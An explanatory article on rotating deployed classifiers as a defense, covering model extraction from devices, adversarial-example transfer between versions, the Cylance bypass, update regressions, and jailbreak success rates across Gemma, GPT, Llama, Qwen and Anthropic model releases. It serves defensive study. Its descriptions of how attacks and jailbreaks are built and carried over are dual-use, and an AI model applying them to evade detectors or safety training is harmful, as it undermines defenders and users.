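# Frequent model rotation and moving-target defenses for deployed classifiers

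## What is model rotation, and which attacks is it meant to stop?

Model rotation means replacing a machine-learning classifier, on a schedule or after some event, with a newly trained one that does the same job. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a few categories, such as malware and not malware. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. Each trained release, with its own weights, is a version. Vendors also retrain for other reasons, mostly to maintain accuracy as the world changes. Rotation as a security measure is meant to make what an attacker has learned about one version go out of date. Security researchers call defenses that keep changing a system for this purpose moving-target defenses.

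The idea matters most for classifiers that run on the user's own device. Microsoft's Edge browser has a Scareware blocker, a computer-vision model that detects and stops full-screen pages posing as virus alerts. According to Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025), it runs by default on computers with more than 2 GB of memory and four processor cores. Google's Chrome similarly checks for phishing pages, which imitate a bank or an employer to collect passwords. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues found in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024) that Chrome periodically downloads two models for this, separately from browser updates. One analyzes a page's address, structure and words, and the other its appearance.

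When Chrome's on-device model gives a page a high score, the browser sends data about the page to Google's servers, and the user sees a warning only if the servers agree. Daniel Rubery explained this for the project on Chromium's developer list, in reply to a question from Hoang Nguyen Dai (2025, *How visual model in client-side detection works?*). A page that scores low on the device never triggers the server check.

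A different example is the traffic-sign recognizer in a car, which uses a camera behind the windshield to detect stop signs and speed limits so that the car can show them to the driver or act on them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of such cameras at at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

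Running these models locally helps with privacy and speed. Microsoft says on its support page that Edge's blocker sends no screenshots to the cloud. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) reports that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so a detector that waits for a central service to visit the page will often be too late.

A model that runs on a device has to ship with its weights, and anyone can install the app. Recovering a model's weights, or a working copy of it, from a device or app is called extraction. Encryption gives only limited protection, because the app must decrypt the model in memory before running it, as Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of security for AI on phones. Custom encryption and unusual file formats still defeat some attempts. Even so, Nayan, Guo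 and colleagues (2024), in another *SoK*, recovered about 16,500 models, 3,000 of them distinct, from about 210,000 Android apps. A car's computer is harder to open. Wang and colleagues knew of no extraction method that works on commercial sign recognizers in general, although *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a Chaos Computer Club talk, describes a hardware attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer that could extract arbitrary code and user data.

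### What an attacker does with a copy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while the input keeps its purpose. The altered malware still runs; a driver still reads the altered stop sign as a stop sign. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, write it down for a version M₁ and an input x. The attacker looks for a changed input x̃ = x + δ such that

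M₁(x̃) = t, with d(x, x̃) < ε

where t is a wrong label of the attacker's choosing, d measures how far apart the two inputs are, and ε is the perturbation budget, the amount of change the attacker may make. This suits pictures, where a small distance means that a person sees no difference. It suits program files less well. Nobody looks at the bytes of a file, and an attacker can add a great many of them as long as the program still works.

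A white-box attack computes the alteration from the target version's own weights, which show which changes move the score most, so that the attacker need not guess. The gain can be large. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, gives figures for REOM, a tool that turns compiled phone models back into a form that an attacker can compute on. White-box attacks on the recovered models succeeded 89.03% of the time, against 10.23% for ordinary attacks made without the weights. (Official usage is a little stricter. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, keeps "white-box" for attackers who know everything, training data included, and counts an attacker with the weights but not the data as "gray-box". Someone who has lifted a model out of a phone normally has no training data. "White-box" here means full knowledge of the weights.)

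An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can find or train a substitute model and attack that instead, because an adversarial example built on one model often fools another trained for the same task. This is called transfer, and the transfer rate is the share of examples that fool the second model. Results vary widely. One attack that Huang and colleagues describe exploited app developers' habit of starting from public models, and it succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and car against commercial sign recognizers, and 28 had no effect, though the attack worked every time on certain functions. Part of the reason for the failures may lie outside the classifier. Many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could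 detect it.

Rotation depends on a low transfer rate from an old version to its replacement. Conditions seem unfavorable to the defender, since the same company trains both models for the same task and usually on much the same data. Ding and colleagues expect models trained on identical data to converge and share most of their weaknesses, even when training starts from different random values. Attackers can also collect old versions. After three replacements, an attacker may hold three of them and can look for alterations that fool all three at once, which should improve the odds against the fourth. A defender who rotates many times has to worry more about this compound transfer than about transfer between any single pair.

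### The life of one version

In 2019, BlackBerry's antivirus product Cylance went through almost the whole cycle in public. It used a neural network to judge whether program files were malicious. The dates come from the vendor's own account and the CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

1. The vendor releases a version. Customers install it, and so can anybody who wants to take it apart.
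2. Someone extracts the model, or learns enough about it to predict its answers. With Cylance, researchers at Skylight Cyber isolated the particular features of a file on which the network leaned too heavily.
3. The attacker builds a working attack. The researchers found that adding certain text strings to known malware made the product take it for harmless. They reported success on about 85% of the malicious files they tried; Cylance's own tests gave 50%.
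4. The attack spreads. Here the researchers published it, on July 18, and the CERT Coordination Center judged that even unsophisticated attackers could use it.
5. The vendor releases a replacement. Cylance had a patch by July 21. BlackBerry (2019) corrected the scoring in its cloud first and promised new software for customers' machines "in the next few days".
6. The last device updates. Machines that had connected to Cylance's services since July 21 should have patched themselves silently. One that stayed offline kept the old model, and the old weakness with it.

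Rotation does not prevent extraction, because the vendor delivers the replacement the same way as the old model and an attacker can copy it the same way. It can help later in the cycle, by voiding an attack that is spreading, or one that nobody has used yet if the vendor is quick. The attacker then has to extract the new model and build the attack again. The size of this setback depends on how much of the attacker's earlier work still applies. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar tricks more laborious, but thought the features left in the model "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". The files that Skylight Cyber had altered therefore no longer evaded detection, but the method for finding new alterations remained usable. The case does not isolate the effect of retraining, because Cylance added tamper checks and removed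 the weakest features as well as strengthening the model.

Ding and colleagues describe a model that stays on its owner's servers until a breach, when the owner retires the leaked version and deploys the next, using one version at a time. They assume that the owner can detect the breach, which is reasonable for servers because intrusion detection is well established. But an attacker can extract a model from an app on their own phone, where the vendor can't detect it. A vendor of on-device classifiers is therefore better off treating each version as leaked from the day it ships and replacing it on a schedule, without waiting for evidence of a leak.

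### Outside attackers and device owners

Whether model rotation helps depends on the attacker. An outside attacker sends malicious content to other people's devices, while a device-owner attacker wants to defeat a classifier on their own device.

Microsoft tracked a scam that used a full-screen page to pose as law enforcement and demand payment to unlock the computer. Before the first user reported it, 30% of its targets had already seen it. When the same scam later appeared on a new site, SmartScreen, Microsoft's online blocking service, blocked it after it had reached 5% of its targets. The scammer is an outside attacker who can test the page against a copy of Edge at home but can't control which version the victims run. Rotation can't protect visitors to a site that lasts only ten minutes, because no replacement model will arrive in time. It can help when a scam is reused, as this one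 was, because a page that evaded last month's version must also evade this month's. While an update is still spreading, some victims run the old version and some the new, so the scammer has to fool both or lose part of the audience.

Suppose a messaging app checks pictures on the sender's phone before they go out, and the sender wants to get a forbidden one through. The sender can refuse the update, test altered copies offline as many times as they like, and send one only once the classifier on the phone approves it. A better model doesn't help if it never reaches the phone, unless the service rejects old versions of the model. Often the device's owner doesn't even need an adversarial example, since some checks can be turned off. Edge users can turn off SmartScreen, for instance, although Microsoft advises against it.

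Huang and colleagues similarly argue that copying a model from one's own installation is easy, while controlling the inputs to someone else's is hard, because users normally choose their own inputs. That is true of a photo app, whose owner points the camera, but much less so of phishing and malware detectors, which examine what strangers have written. Road signs fall somewhere between, since the attacker has to alter the street. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) includes a demonstration in which stickers on the road led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because the driver can take over at any time.

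Rotation does not stop some attacks on shipped models, whoever carries them out. A rival who copies a model in order to use it still has a useful model after the vendor replaces the original. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that one automated tool reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps. Attackers can also change the weights on a device, or the code around them. An update might overwrite those changes if the device accepts it, but it would work as well with the old weights as with new ones.

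### Rotation and random choice

Another defense keeps several models and picks one at random for each input, so the attacker cannot know which one will classify it. This is sometimes also called a moving-target defense, but it relies on a different kind of secret. If all the models ship to the device, one extraction yields all of them, and the attacker can build an example that fools most of them and accept an occasional miss. Rotation relies on the next version not being on any device until the vendor releases it, so the attacker cannot copy it in advance.

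Ding and colleagues contrast a sequence of model versions with an ensemble, a group of models that judge each input together. An attacker knows either all of an ensemble's members or none, but in a sequence of versions the attacker knows every earlier one and lacks the current one. Ensemble training also requires setting the number of models in advance, while a defender who replaces versions after leaks cannot tell how many will be needed. On phones and PCs, however, the attacker lacks the current version only until somebody extracts it.

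The value of rotation depends on three quantities. The transfer rate, including compound transfer, is the share of old adversarial examples that still work on the new version. If nearly all of them do, replacing the model accomplishes very little, however often the vendor does it. The attack-ready delay is the time from a version's release until a working attack on it is in use. The delivery lag is the time from a version's release until a given device runs it, and until then the device keeps the version that attackers know best. A device benefits only between receiving the update and the start of attacks that work on it, so it gains nothing if the delivery lag is longer than the attack-ready delay. Cylance's customers had a patch three days after the bypass became public and, if their machines were online, were probably running it within the week. Neither BlackBerry nor the CERT Coordination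 Center recorded how long the patched model then resisted new attacks.

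## Does an attack made on one version fool a retrained one?

An attack made on one version often fools a retrained one, at least in part. In published experiments, the share of the damage that carries over from one model to another ranges from almost none to nearly all. Some of that variation is real, and some comes from researchers counting transfers in different ways.

### How to count a transfer

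Let M₁ and M₂ be successive versions of a classifier, x̃ an input altered to fool M₁, and y its correct label. The transfer rate from version 1 to version 2 is

T(1→2) = (number of x̃ with M₁(x̃) ≠ y and M₂(x̃) ≠ y) ÷ (number of x̃ with M₁(x̃) ≠ y)

A count of attacks that transfer from version 1 to version 2 should include only inputs that both versions classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, version 2's ordinary mistakes would be counted as transfers.

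The denominator is the number of examples that fooled version 1. Some researchers divide by all attempts instead, which can give a very different number. In this invented example, an attacker alters 1,000 photographs of stop signs to fool a sign recognizer:

| Attack on version 1 | Fool version 1 | Also fool version 2 | Share of successes | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, small budget | 800 | 200 | 25% | 20% |
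| Any wrong answer, small budget, weaker method | 100 | 25 | 25% | 2.5% |
| One chosen wrong answer, small budget | 500 | 25 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Any wrong answer, larger budget | 950 | 570 | 60% | 57% |

The first two attacks have the same transfer rate, though their figures in the last column differ by a factor of eight. The transfer rate is the better guide to what rotation achieves, because an attacker who holds version 1 can test every photograph against it first and use only the ones that succeed.

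The third row shows a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80". An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Targeted attacks transfer less because version 2 may misread the sign as something else. Malware and phishing detectors don't get this benefit because they have only two answers. The only wrong answer for a malicious file is "harmless", so the two kinds of attack are the same.

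Few studies report the transfer rate in this form. Many instead give the second model's accuracy on the altered inputs, or the drop in some quality score, so it isn't safe to rank their figures.

### Why examples transfer

A classifier's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Training pushes the loss down, and an attacker wants to push it up. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, shows which small changes to the input raise it fastest. If the attacker may change the input by at most ε, the best small change to use against version 1 is ε·u₁, where u₁ is the direction of length one that best matches version 1's gradient. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, work out what a change of this kind does to a second model:

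L₂(x + ε·u₁) ≈ L₂(x) + ε⟨∇L₂(x), u₁⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two directions agree and zero when they are at right angles. Nafez and colleagues considered a public speech recognizer and a private model that a company adapted from it, but the formula applies equally well to an old and a new version of a classifier.

If distance means straight-line distance, the share of the harm that carries over is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. With a cosine of 0.25, the old attack does a quarter of the harm that a direct attack on version 2 would do with the same budget. The attacker could compensate by changing the input about four times as much. This is a rule of thumb, since the formula holds only for small changes, but it suggests why the perturbation budget matters so much to rotation. Changing the input four times as much may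 spoil a photograph but will rarely spoil a program file.

Retraining from a new random start gives the model completely different weights, and one might expect unrelated gradients as a result. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use some simple algebra to show that this doesn't follow. Take a network that turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and computes its score as a weighted sum, w·φ(x). Now build a second network that scrambles the internal numbers with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the final weights to compensate:

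φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw, so that w′·φ′(x) = w·φ(x)

Two networks can have different internal numbers and final weights but give the same score to every possible input, so any altered input that fools one also fools the other. Two real versions are never that alike, but they learn the same task from similar data, so they tend to behave similarly.

Attacks made directly on a network's internal numbers transfer poorly. Suppose the second network's internal numbers are a random rotation of the first's, and an attacker adds a disturbance to them. The share of the harm that carries over is again a cosine, and its average size is only about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of internal numbers. For H = 512 that is about 3.5%, and half the time the disturbance pushes in the wrong direction for the attacker. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on the internal numbers of trained image classifiers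 succeeded on the model they came from and mostly failed on others. This gives a vendor little protection, because an outside attacker can't reach the internals of a model on somebody else's phone and can only alter the input, and input attacks do transfer.

Models also resemble each other because they rely on the same features. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) marked the pixels that most influenced a classifier's answer. An ordinary image classifier given a picture of an ostrich relied mostly on feather texture and patches of background. After adversarial training, the same architecture relied on the head, body and legs. Adversarial training uses altered images so that the model learns to withstand them. Any good classifier is likely to use the head, body and legs, so an alteration that disturbs them should harm many models. Closely related models shared features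 even with ordinary training, and adversarial examples made on the small DenseNet121 transferred strongly to the larger DenseNet201. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from inspecting example images. Awad and colleagues did not change the features and measure the effect on transfer.

### New seeds, new data, fine-tuning and new architectures

The smallest possible replacement keeps the data, architecture and training procedure and changes only the random seed, which sets random choices in training such as the starting weights. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, all to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They computed a single pattern to add to any of 20 pictures from one class so that a classifier would label the picture as another class of their choice. The pattern worked about as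 often, or slightly less often, on models that were not used to compute it as on those that were.

That is a strong result for a targeted attack, but the test was small and the budgets were very large. The smallest let every pixel change by 0.25, a quarter of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Raising the budget further strengthened the attack on the original model without improving transfer. This doesn't fit the rule of thumb above, but that rule is a formula for small changes and is of little use for changes this large. A new seed also failed to stop transfer in a file classifier that Gmail uses, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025).

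Instead of training from scratch, vendors often fine-tune, or continue training an existing model on additional data. This is cheaper, but the new version inherits most of the old one. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public speech recognizers for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed untargeted attacks on the public models alone, without querying the fine-tuned ones, and kept the added noise at least 27 decibels below the speech, or at most about a five-hundredth of its power. The fine-tuned models' average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred words spoken, rose from 16.4 to 92.6, making the transcripts nearly useless. They report that the weakness persisted after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

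A vendor who makes version 2 by fine-tuning version 1 faces much the same problem. The attacker already has version 1 on their phone, so they don't need a public base model.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tried something similar with driving models, partly to see what happens when a firmware update gives the victim's car a different model from the attacker's copy. In their attack, a car drives ahead of the victim's and shows patches on a screen on its back that make the victim's car steer where the attacker wants. The researchers computed the patches on one variant of a driving model and tested them in a simulator on another variant with the same visual network but different decision layers. On all four test routes, the victim's car followed the attacker's intended path to the end. After 15 rounds of fine-tuning on more driving data, the second model still followed that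 path for 100%, 89%, 100% and 79% of its length.

These figures overstate how well any single patch transfers. The attacker's car tracks the victim and switches patches when the victim strays, so a partly effective patch may be enough. The share of patch switches after which the victim steered in the intended direction averaged 87% for the second model before fine-tuning and 73% after. Fine-tuning therefore weakened the attack somewhat, though four simulated routes are a small sample.

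None of these experiments changed only the training data. In the closest test, Nafez and colleagues let the attacker fine-tune a substitute model on the attacker's own data, starting from the same public recognizer as the target. Examples made on the substitute still fooled the target, even though the target had been trained specifically to resist attacks made on the public model. Sharing a starting model seems to have mattered more in that test than sharing training data. Vendors usually train a new version on newer samples with a new seed, and perhaps a modified architecture, so the effect of each change is hard to separate.

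Changing the architecture made much more difference in a study of satellite images. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models that compare two pictures of the same place and report what has changed, for example from cropland to buildings. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255. Attacks computed on a model's own weights lowered its score by 88.11% on average, while the same altered images lowered the scores of the other five models by only 4.43%. The transferred attacks still had some effect, since random noise within the same limit lowered scores by at most 0.05%.

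Most of the larger transfers were between models with related encoders, the parts of the network that first process the picture. CPGNet and BGSNet use the same encoder design. Attacks made on CPGNet reduced BGSNet's score by 26.59%, while attacks made on BGSNet reduced CPGNet's by 12.76%. The transfer rate from an old model to a new one is therefore a poor guide to the rate from new to old, which also matters while an update is spreading.

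Yu and colleagues compared different designs, which differ more than most vendors' successive releases do. They also warn against treating the low average as evidence of security, because they didn't test attacks designed to transfer.

Some attacks made on one version also fool a retrained one. *SegTrans* (2025) describes one against models that label every pixel of an image, a task similar to classification. Pruning the target, which means deleting some of its weights, did not stop the attack. At a pruning rate of 0.7, the target had lost much of its ordinary performance, and the altered images still kept its score down to 8.55%. The score is a percentage measuring how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Adversarial training of the target weakened the attack only slightly.

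### A hardened version can be a better source of attacks

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier more robust, and a vendor might reasonably want to combine it with rotation, but Awad and colleagues found a drawback. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with standard versions of the same designs. To test transfer, they altered 2,000 images to fool small models from four families, with pixel changes limited to 16 steps out of 255, and tested them on larger models from eight families. The table gives the larger models' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

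| Model the attacker used | Accuracy of standard targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The adversarially trained models classified only about 50 to 72% of unaltered pictures correctly, so 48.09% accuracy under attack is a fairly modest drop. This is the best of the table's four cases, and it applies to a vendor who ships an ordinary version 1 and then hardens version 2. The next rotation is less favorable because the attacker then has a copy of a hardened version. If version 3 is hardened too, the relevant accuracy is 13.16%.

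How far this applies to real releases is unclear. The experiment's adversarial training prepared models for changes of 2 steps per pixel, but the attack used 16. The source and target models also had different architectures and were not successive versions of one product. Still, two hardened versions of the same product would presumably have even more in common than a small hardened network and a large one from another family.

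### Speech recognition, where attacks failed to transfer

The best-known evidence against transfer comes from speech recognition. In *The Faults in our ASRs* (automatic speech recognition systems), Abdullah and colleagues (2020) reported that attacks computed from one recognizer's gradients generally fail on others, even when the recognizers were trained identically. If that held for classifiers in general, a vendor could rotate models simply by retraining.

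*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the explanation. It suggests that the attacks had overfitted to DeepSpeech, the recognizer they came from, by relying on details specific to it. On this view, how robust the alteration is matters more than how similar the two models are. One piece of evidence is that an earlier attack called CommanderSong transferred from Kaldi, an open-source recognizer, to the commercial service iFlytek. Its designers had added random noise while building their recordings so that the effect wouldn't depend on fine details.

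The 2026 results of Nafez and colleagues appear to contradict the 2020 results because the two measure different things. The 2020 attacks were designed to make a recognizer the attacker had never seen output a particular sentence, so the whole string of words had to be right. Nafez and colleagues counted any error, and they tested their attacks on descendants of the attacked model rather than on separately trained models. Both differences made transfer easier in the 2026 tests.

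The newer result is probably more relevant to on-device classifiers. A scam detector outputs a score, and the scammer wants that score below a threshold, which is closer to causing any error than to forcing a specific transcript.

### When retraining breaks an attack

Retraining works best against attacks that barely fooled the original model. If an altered file scores just below version 1's threshold, a small shift in the new version is enough to catch it. The 2020 speech attacks may have been like this, and the satellite attack made only tiny changes and wasn't designed to transfer. Awad and colleagues allowed eight times as much change per pixel and used a method designed to transfer between architectures, and even standard models fell to about 33% accuracy. Their figure and the satellite study's 4.43% measure different things, but the difference in attack strength probably explains much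 of the contrast.

The other large factor is how much of the old version survives in the new one. Fine-tuned descendants resisted attacks poorly, and models that shared an encoder did worse than unrelated ones. Gupta and colleagues found some sign of a similar pattern in models that handle both pictures and text. Text attacks built on two of the 16 models tended to work better on others with the same underlying language model. The same attack could succeed anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time, depending on the target.

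An average transfer rate of 25% might mean that each old adversarial example has a one-in-four chance of fooling the retrained model, or that a quarter of the examples will keep working after several more rotations. The second case is worse for the defender, because the attacker can keep those examples and drop the rest. One way to look for them is to check which examples fool several old versions at once, which is called compound transfer.

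*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites 2021 work by Katzir and Elovici showing that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial example will fool an unseen model. This uncertainty hinders an attacker when the classifier runs on a remote server, since each wrong guess may alert the defender. If the classifier ships to phones, the uncertainty lasts only until the attacker receives the retrained version and can test the old examples on it.

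### Replaying an old attack and computing a new one

The transfer figures above concern replay, in which the attacker sends inputs made for an old model to a new one unchanged. An attacker who has extracted version 2 can instead compute a fresh attack on its weights. The transfer figures don't measure the success of that attack, and a new seed or new data shouldn't be expected to reduce it. In the satellite study, where transfer between models was so weak, attacks computed directly on each of the six models reduced that model's score by 85 to 90%.

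*Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Thakur, Ding and Li, 2020) tested a retrained classifier on pictures altered to fool the old version and on pictures altered to fool the new one. The experiment is old and the pictures are small, but it shows the difference well. The original classifier was about 92% accurate on CIFAR10, and DeepFool, a white-box attack, fooled it 99% of the time. Thakur, Ding and Li added 50,000 altered pictures to the 50,000 ordinary ones and retrained. The new model correctly classified 90.13% of the test pictures altered to fool the old one, almost matching its accuracy on unaltered pictures. But when they ran DeepFool again on the new weights, it still fooled the model 99% of the time. The success rate of a second white-box attack went from 100% to 99%.

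A vendor who tested the retrained model only against a collection of known attacks would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Such a collection is still worth keeping, since replaying old attacks takes little effort and many attackers will try it. But the test result soon goes out of date, because it covers the new version only as of release day, before attackers have had time to develop new attacks against it.

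Thakur and colleagues also tried an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every picture. They class it as black-box because it works without the target's weights. It fooled the classifier on 82% of pictures before retraining and 13% afterward, or 26% when the training data included only 9,000 altered pictures. Retraining therefore helped a great deal against an attacker who couldn't see the new weights, but hardly at all against one who could.

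## Do old attacks keep working across a series of releases?

Old attacks mostly stopped working in the study that tests the question most directly, though it covers language models and not small classifiers. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models. Mitra used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce harmful text that it should refuse. The models ranged from Gemma 1 (2024, 7 billion weights) to Gemma 4 (2026, 31 billion weights).

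For each model, an automated search started from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test collection, and repeatedly reworked them. It saved the best prompt it found in each of 288 slots, to cover many tactics and types of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model, with different random seeds, and then sent the saved prompts unchanged to the other three generations. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies. Under the rule in the paper's second version (November 2026), an attack succeeded if the reply was not a refusal and contained harmful content.

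| Model attacked | Attacks evolved on this model | Attacks replayed from other generations | Original requests, not reworked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | at most 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% |

Attacks evolved on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on that model and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, which is about 7% of the original rate. The share of successful Gemma 3 attacks that also worked on Gemma 4 is probably no higher than that, because some of the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 4 may have failed on Gemma 3.

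In the last column, the original requests succeeded on Gemma 4 more often than the replayed attacks did. The search against Gemma 3 seems to have given the attacks no advantage on Gemma 4, although the comparison is rough because the two sets contain different proportions of each type of harm.

The counts behind the 7% are small. With 288 slots, 2.4% is at most seven prompts per run, and the standard deviation between runs was 2.1 points, nearly as large as the average. With only three runs per model, no comparison between two models can reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Mitra doesn't claim that any does. The automated judge is another weak point. When a larger model reviewed 46 replies that the first judge had called harmful, it agreed on only 34.

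The result also depends on what counts as success. The first version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal. By that measure, fresh attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and replayed attacks 14 to 18% of the time on Gemma 4, a fifth to a quarter of the original rate. Mitra changed the rule because most of those replies were harmless. But a file either gets past a malware detector or doesn't, with no equivalent of a harmless reply, so the looser measure is arguably the closer analogy.

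### The same texts on GPT, Llama and Qwen

In *Robustness Over Time* (2023, since extended to newer models), Liu, Cong and colleagues tested successive releases of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on fixed sets of adversarial texts. Newer releases were not consistently more robust than older ones. In one task, models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative after an attacker had altered the instructions. The November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 got 3.8% right, while the releases just before and after it got between 43 and 56%.

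Only part of that collapse is due to the attack. The November release got only 18.9% right with unaltered instructions, and Liu and colleagues noticed that it often ignored the required answer format. The same release resisted jailbreaks better than the other two.

Weekly tests of GPT-3.5, which began in January 2024, showed an abrupt change in scores between February 12 and 19. OpenAI had moved the default to a new release on February 16. Accuracy on both altered and unaltered texts fell on three tasks and rose on a fourth. GPT-4's weekly scores barely changed.

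These results don't contradict Mitra's. Liu and colleagues took their altered instructions from an existing collection, whose creators had built them on other models such as Google's T5. The texts had no special fit to any GPT release, so a new release had no fit to break. Mitra's search tailored each prompt to one generation, which is closer to the position of an attacker who has copied a version from a device. (The jailbreak tests in *Robustness Over Time* are different again, because they refined each prompt using the target's own replies. They count as fresh attacks.)

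### What a replay test misses

A release that blocks most replayed attacks can still be weak against fresh ones. Attacks evolved on Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 but at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, so a vendor that tested only with replayed attacks would have thought Gemma 3 much safer. Fresh attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3, more than on any other generation.

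The same gap is larger for malware detectors. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) trained a generator to disguise malware, then retrained several detectors on its output. One detector, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, then caught 100% of the old disguised samples. After the generator was retrained against the updated detector, the forest caught only 0.29% of the new samples. Attackers who rebuild their attack every round can keep evading detection for several rounds. In *NetGuise* (2026), new attacks on a network-traffic classifier still succeeded 43.5% of the time after four rounds of retraining.

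### Updates that let old failures through

An update can also make a classifier vulnerable on an input that withstood attack before, which engineers call a regression. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) looked for regressions in seven published image classifiers, all hardened against adversarial examples. They treated one model as the update of another and ran new attacks against each on 2,000 CIFAR10 pictures, changing pixels by up to 8 steps out of 255. Even when the new model was the more robust of the two, roughly 2 to 6% of the pictures withstood attack on the old model but not on the new one.

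An average hides this because gains cancel losses:

new error − old error = newly vulnerable − newly safe

In one pair of models, attacks fooled the old model on 41.55% of pictures and the new one on 40.65%, a small improvement. But 6.30% of pictures became vulnerable with the new model, so 7.20% became safe.

Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, fine-tunes the new model before release. For each training picture it finds a damaging alteration x′ and then adjusts the model f to reduce

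γ·L(y, f(x′)) + α·D(f(x′), f_new(x′)) + β·D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

L is the ordinary loss for the correct label y, and D measures how far apart two models' outputs are. The α term keeps the model close to the trained replacement it starts from. The β term applies only where the old model classified x′ correctly, and penalizes moving away from that answer. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

Angioni and colleagues tested their method on the ten updates with the most regression among those that improved both accuracy and robustness. Simply swapping the models left 3.25 to 6.30% of pictures newly vulnerable. Their method cut that share by an average of 0.18 percentage points, though in one update it raised the share from 4 to 5%. An older method that preserves correct answers on unaltered pictures raised it by 11 points on average. Angioni and colleagues say their method only mitigates the problem.

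For a vendor who rotates models, the method might also help old attacks keep working, because it makes the new version more like the old one and similar models tend to share weaknesses. The experiment didn't test this, since it computed new attacks for each model and didn't replay the old ones.

Some of the same researchers have since found regression in malware detection. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors in three-month steps on apps from 2014 to 2019, using methods that don't require retraining on all the old data. After an update, detectors missed up to 3 to 6% of the malware that the previous version had caught. Adding a penalty for changing correct answers roughly halved this, although the detectors often caught slightly less malware overall. On one dataset, keeping all the old data worked better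 still, with higher detection and regression of 0.54%, against 2.92% for plain fine-tuning. Keeping all the data is hard because of its volume, which Ghiani and colleagues put at about 450,000 new malware samples a day.

These apps were ordinary malware that went undetected again, though nobody had altered them to fool the detector. Each rotation gives every file that the last version blocked another chance to get through. Antivirus products catch some of these files with signatures, which are fixed patterns that match known files, but a slight change to a file can defeat a signature.

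Fixing one weakness can also create another. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), fine-tuning an image classifier against a second type of attack raised its accuracy under that attack from about 11% to almost 70%, but lowered its accuracy under the first type from 84% to between 78 and 80%. Liu and colleagues saw a larger trade-off when they fine-tuned a Qwen model for safety. Its refusal rate on one kind of jailbreak rose from 16% to 91%, while its score on the sentence-judging test fell from 84% to 52%.

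A newer model can be more vulnerable to an old attack partly because it answers more prompts, which makes a loss of robustness hard to identify. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares Anthropic's language model Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 5.02% of the time on Fable 5 and 8.75% on Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 also answers more of the test prompts, and among answered prompts the rates were closer, at 9.7% and 12.1%. For persuasion-based jailbreaks, the gap remained even among answered prompts, and the report calls this "a genuine robustness regression".

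### Malware detectors followed over months

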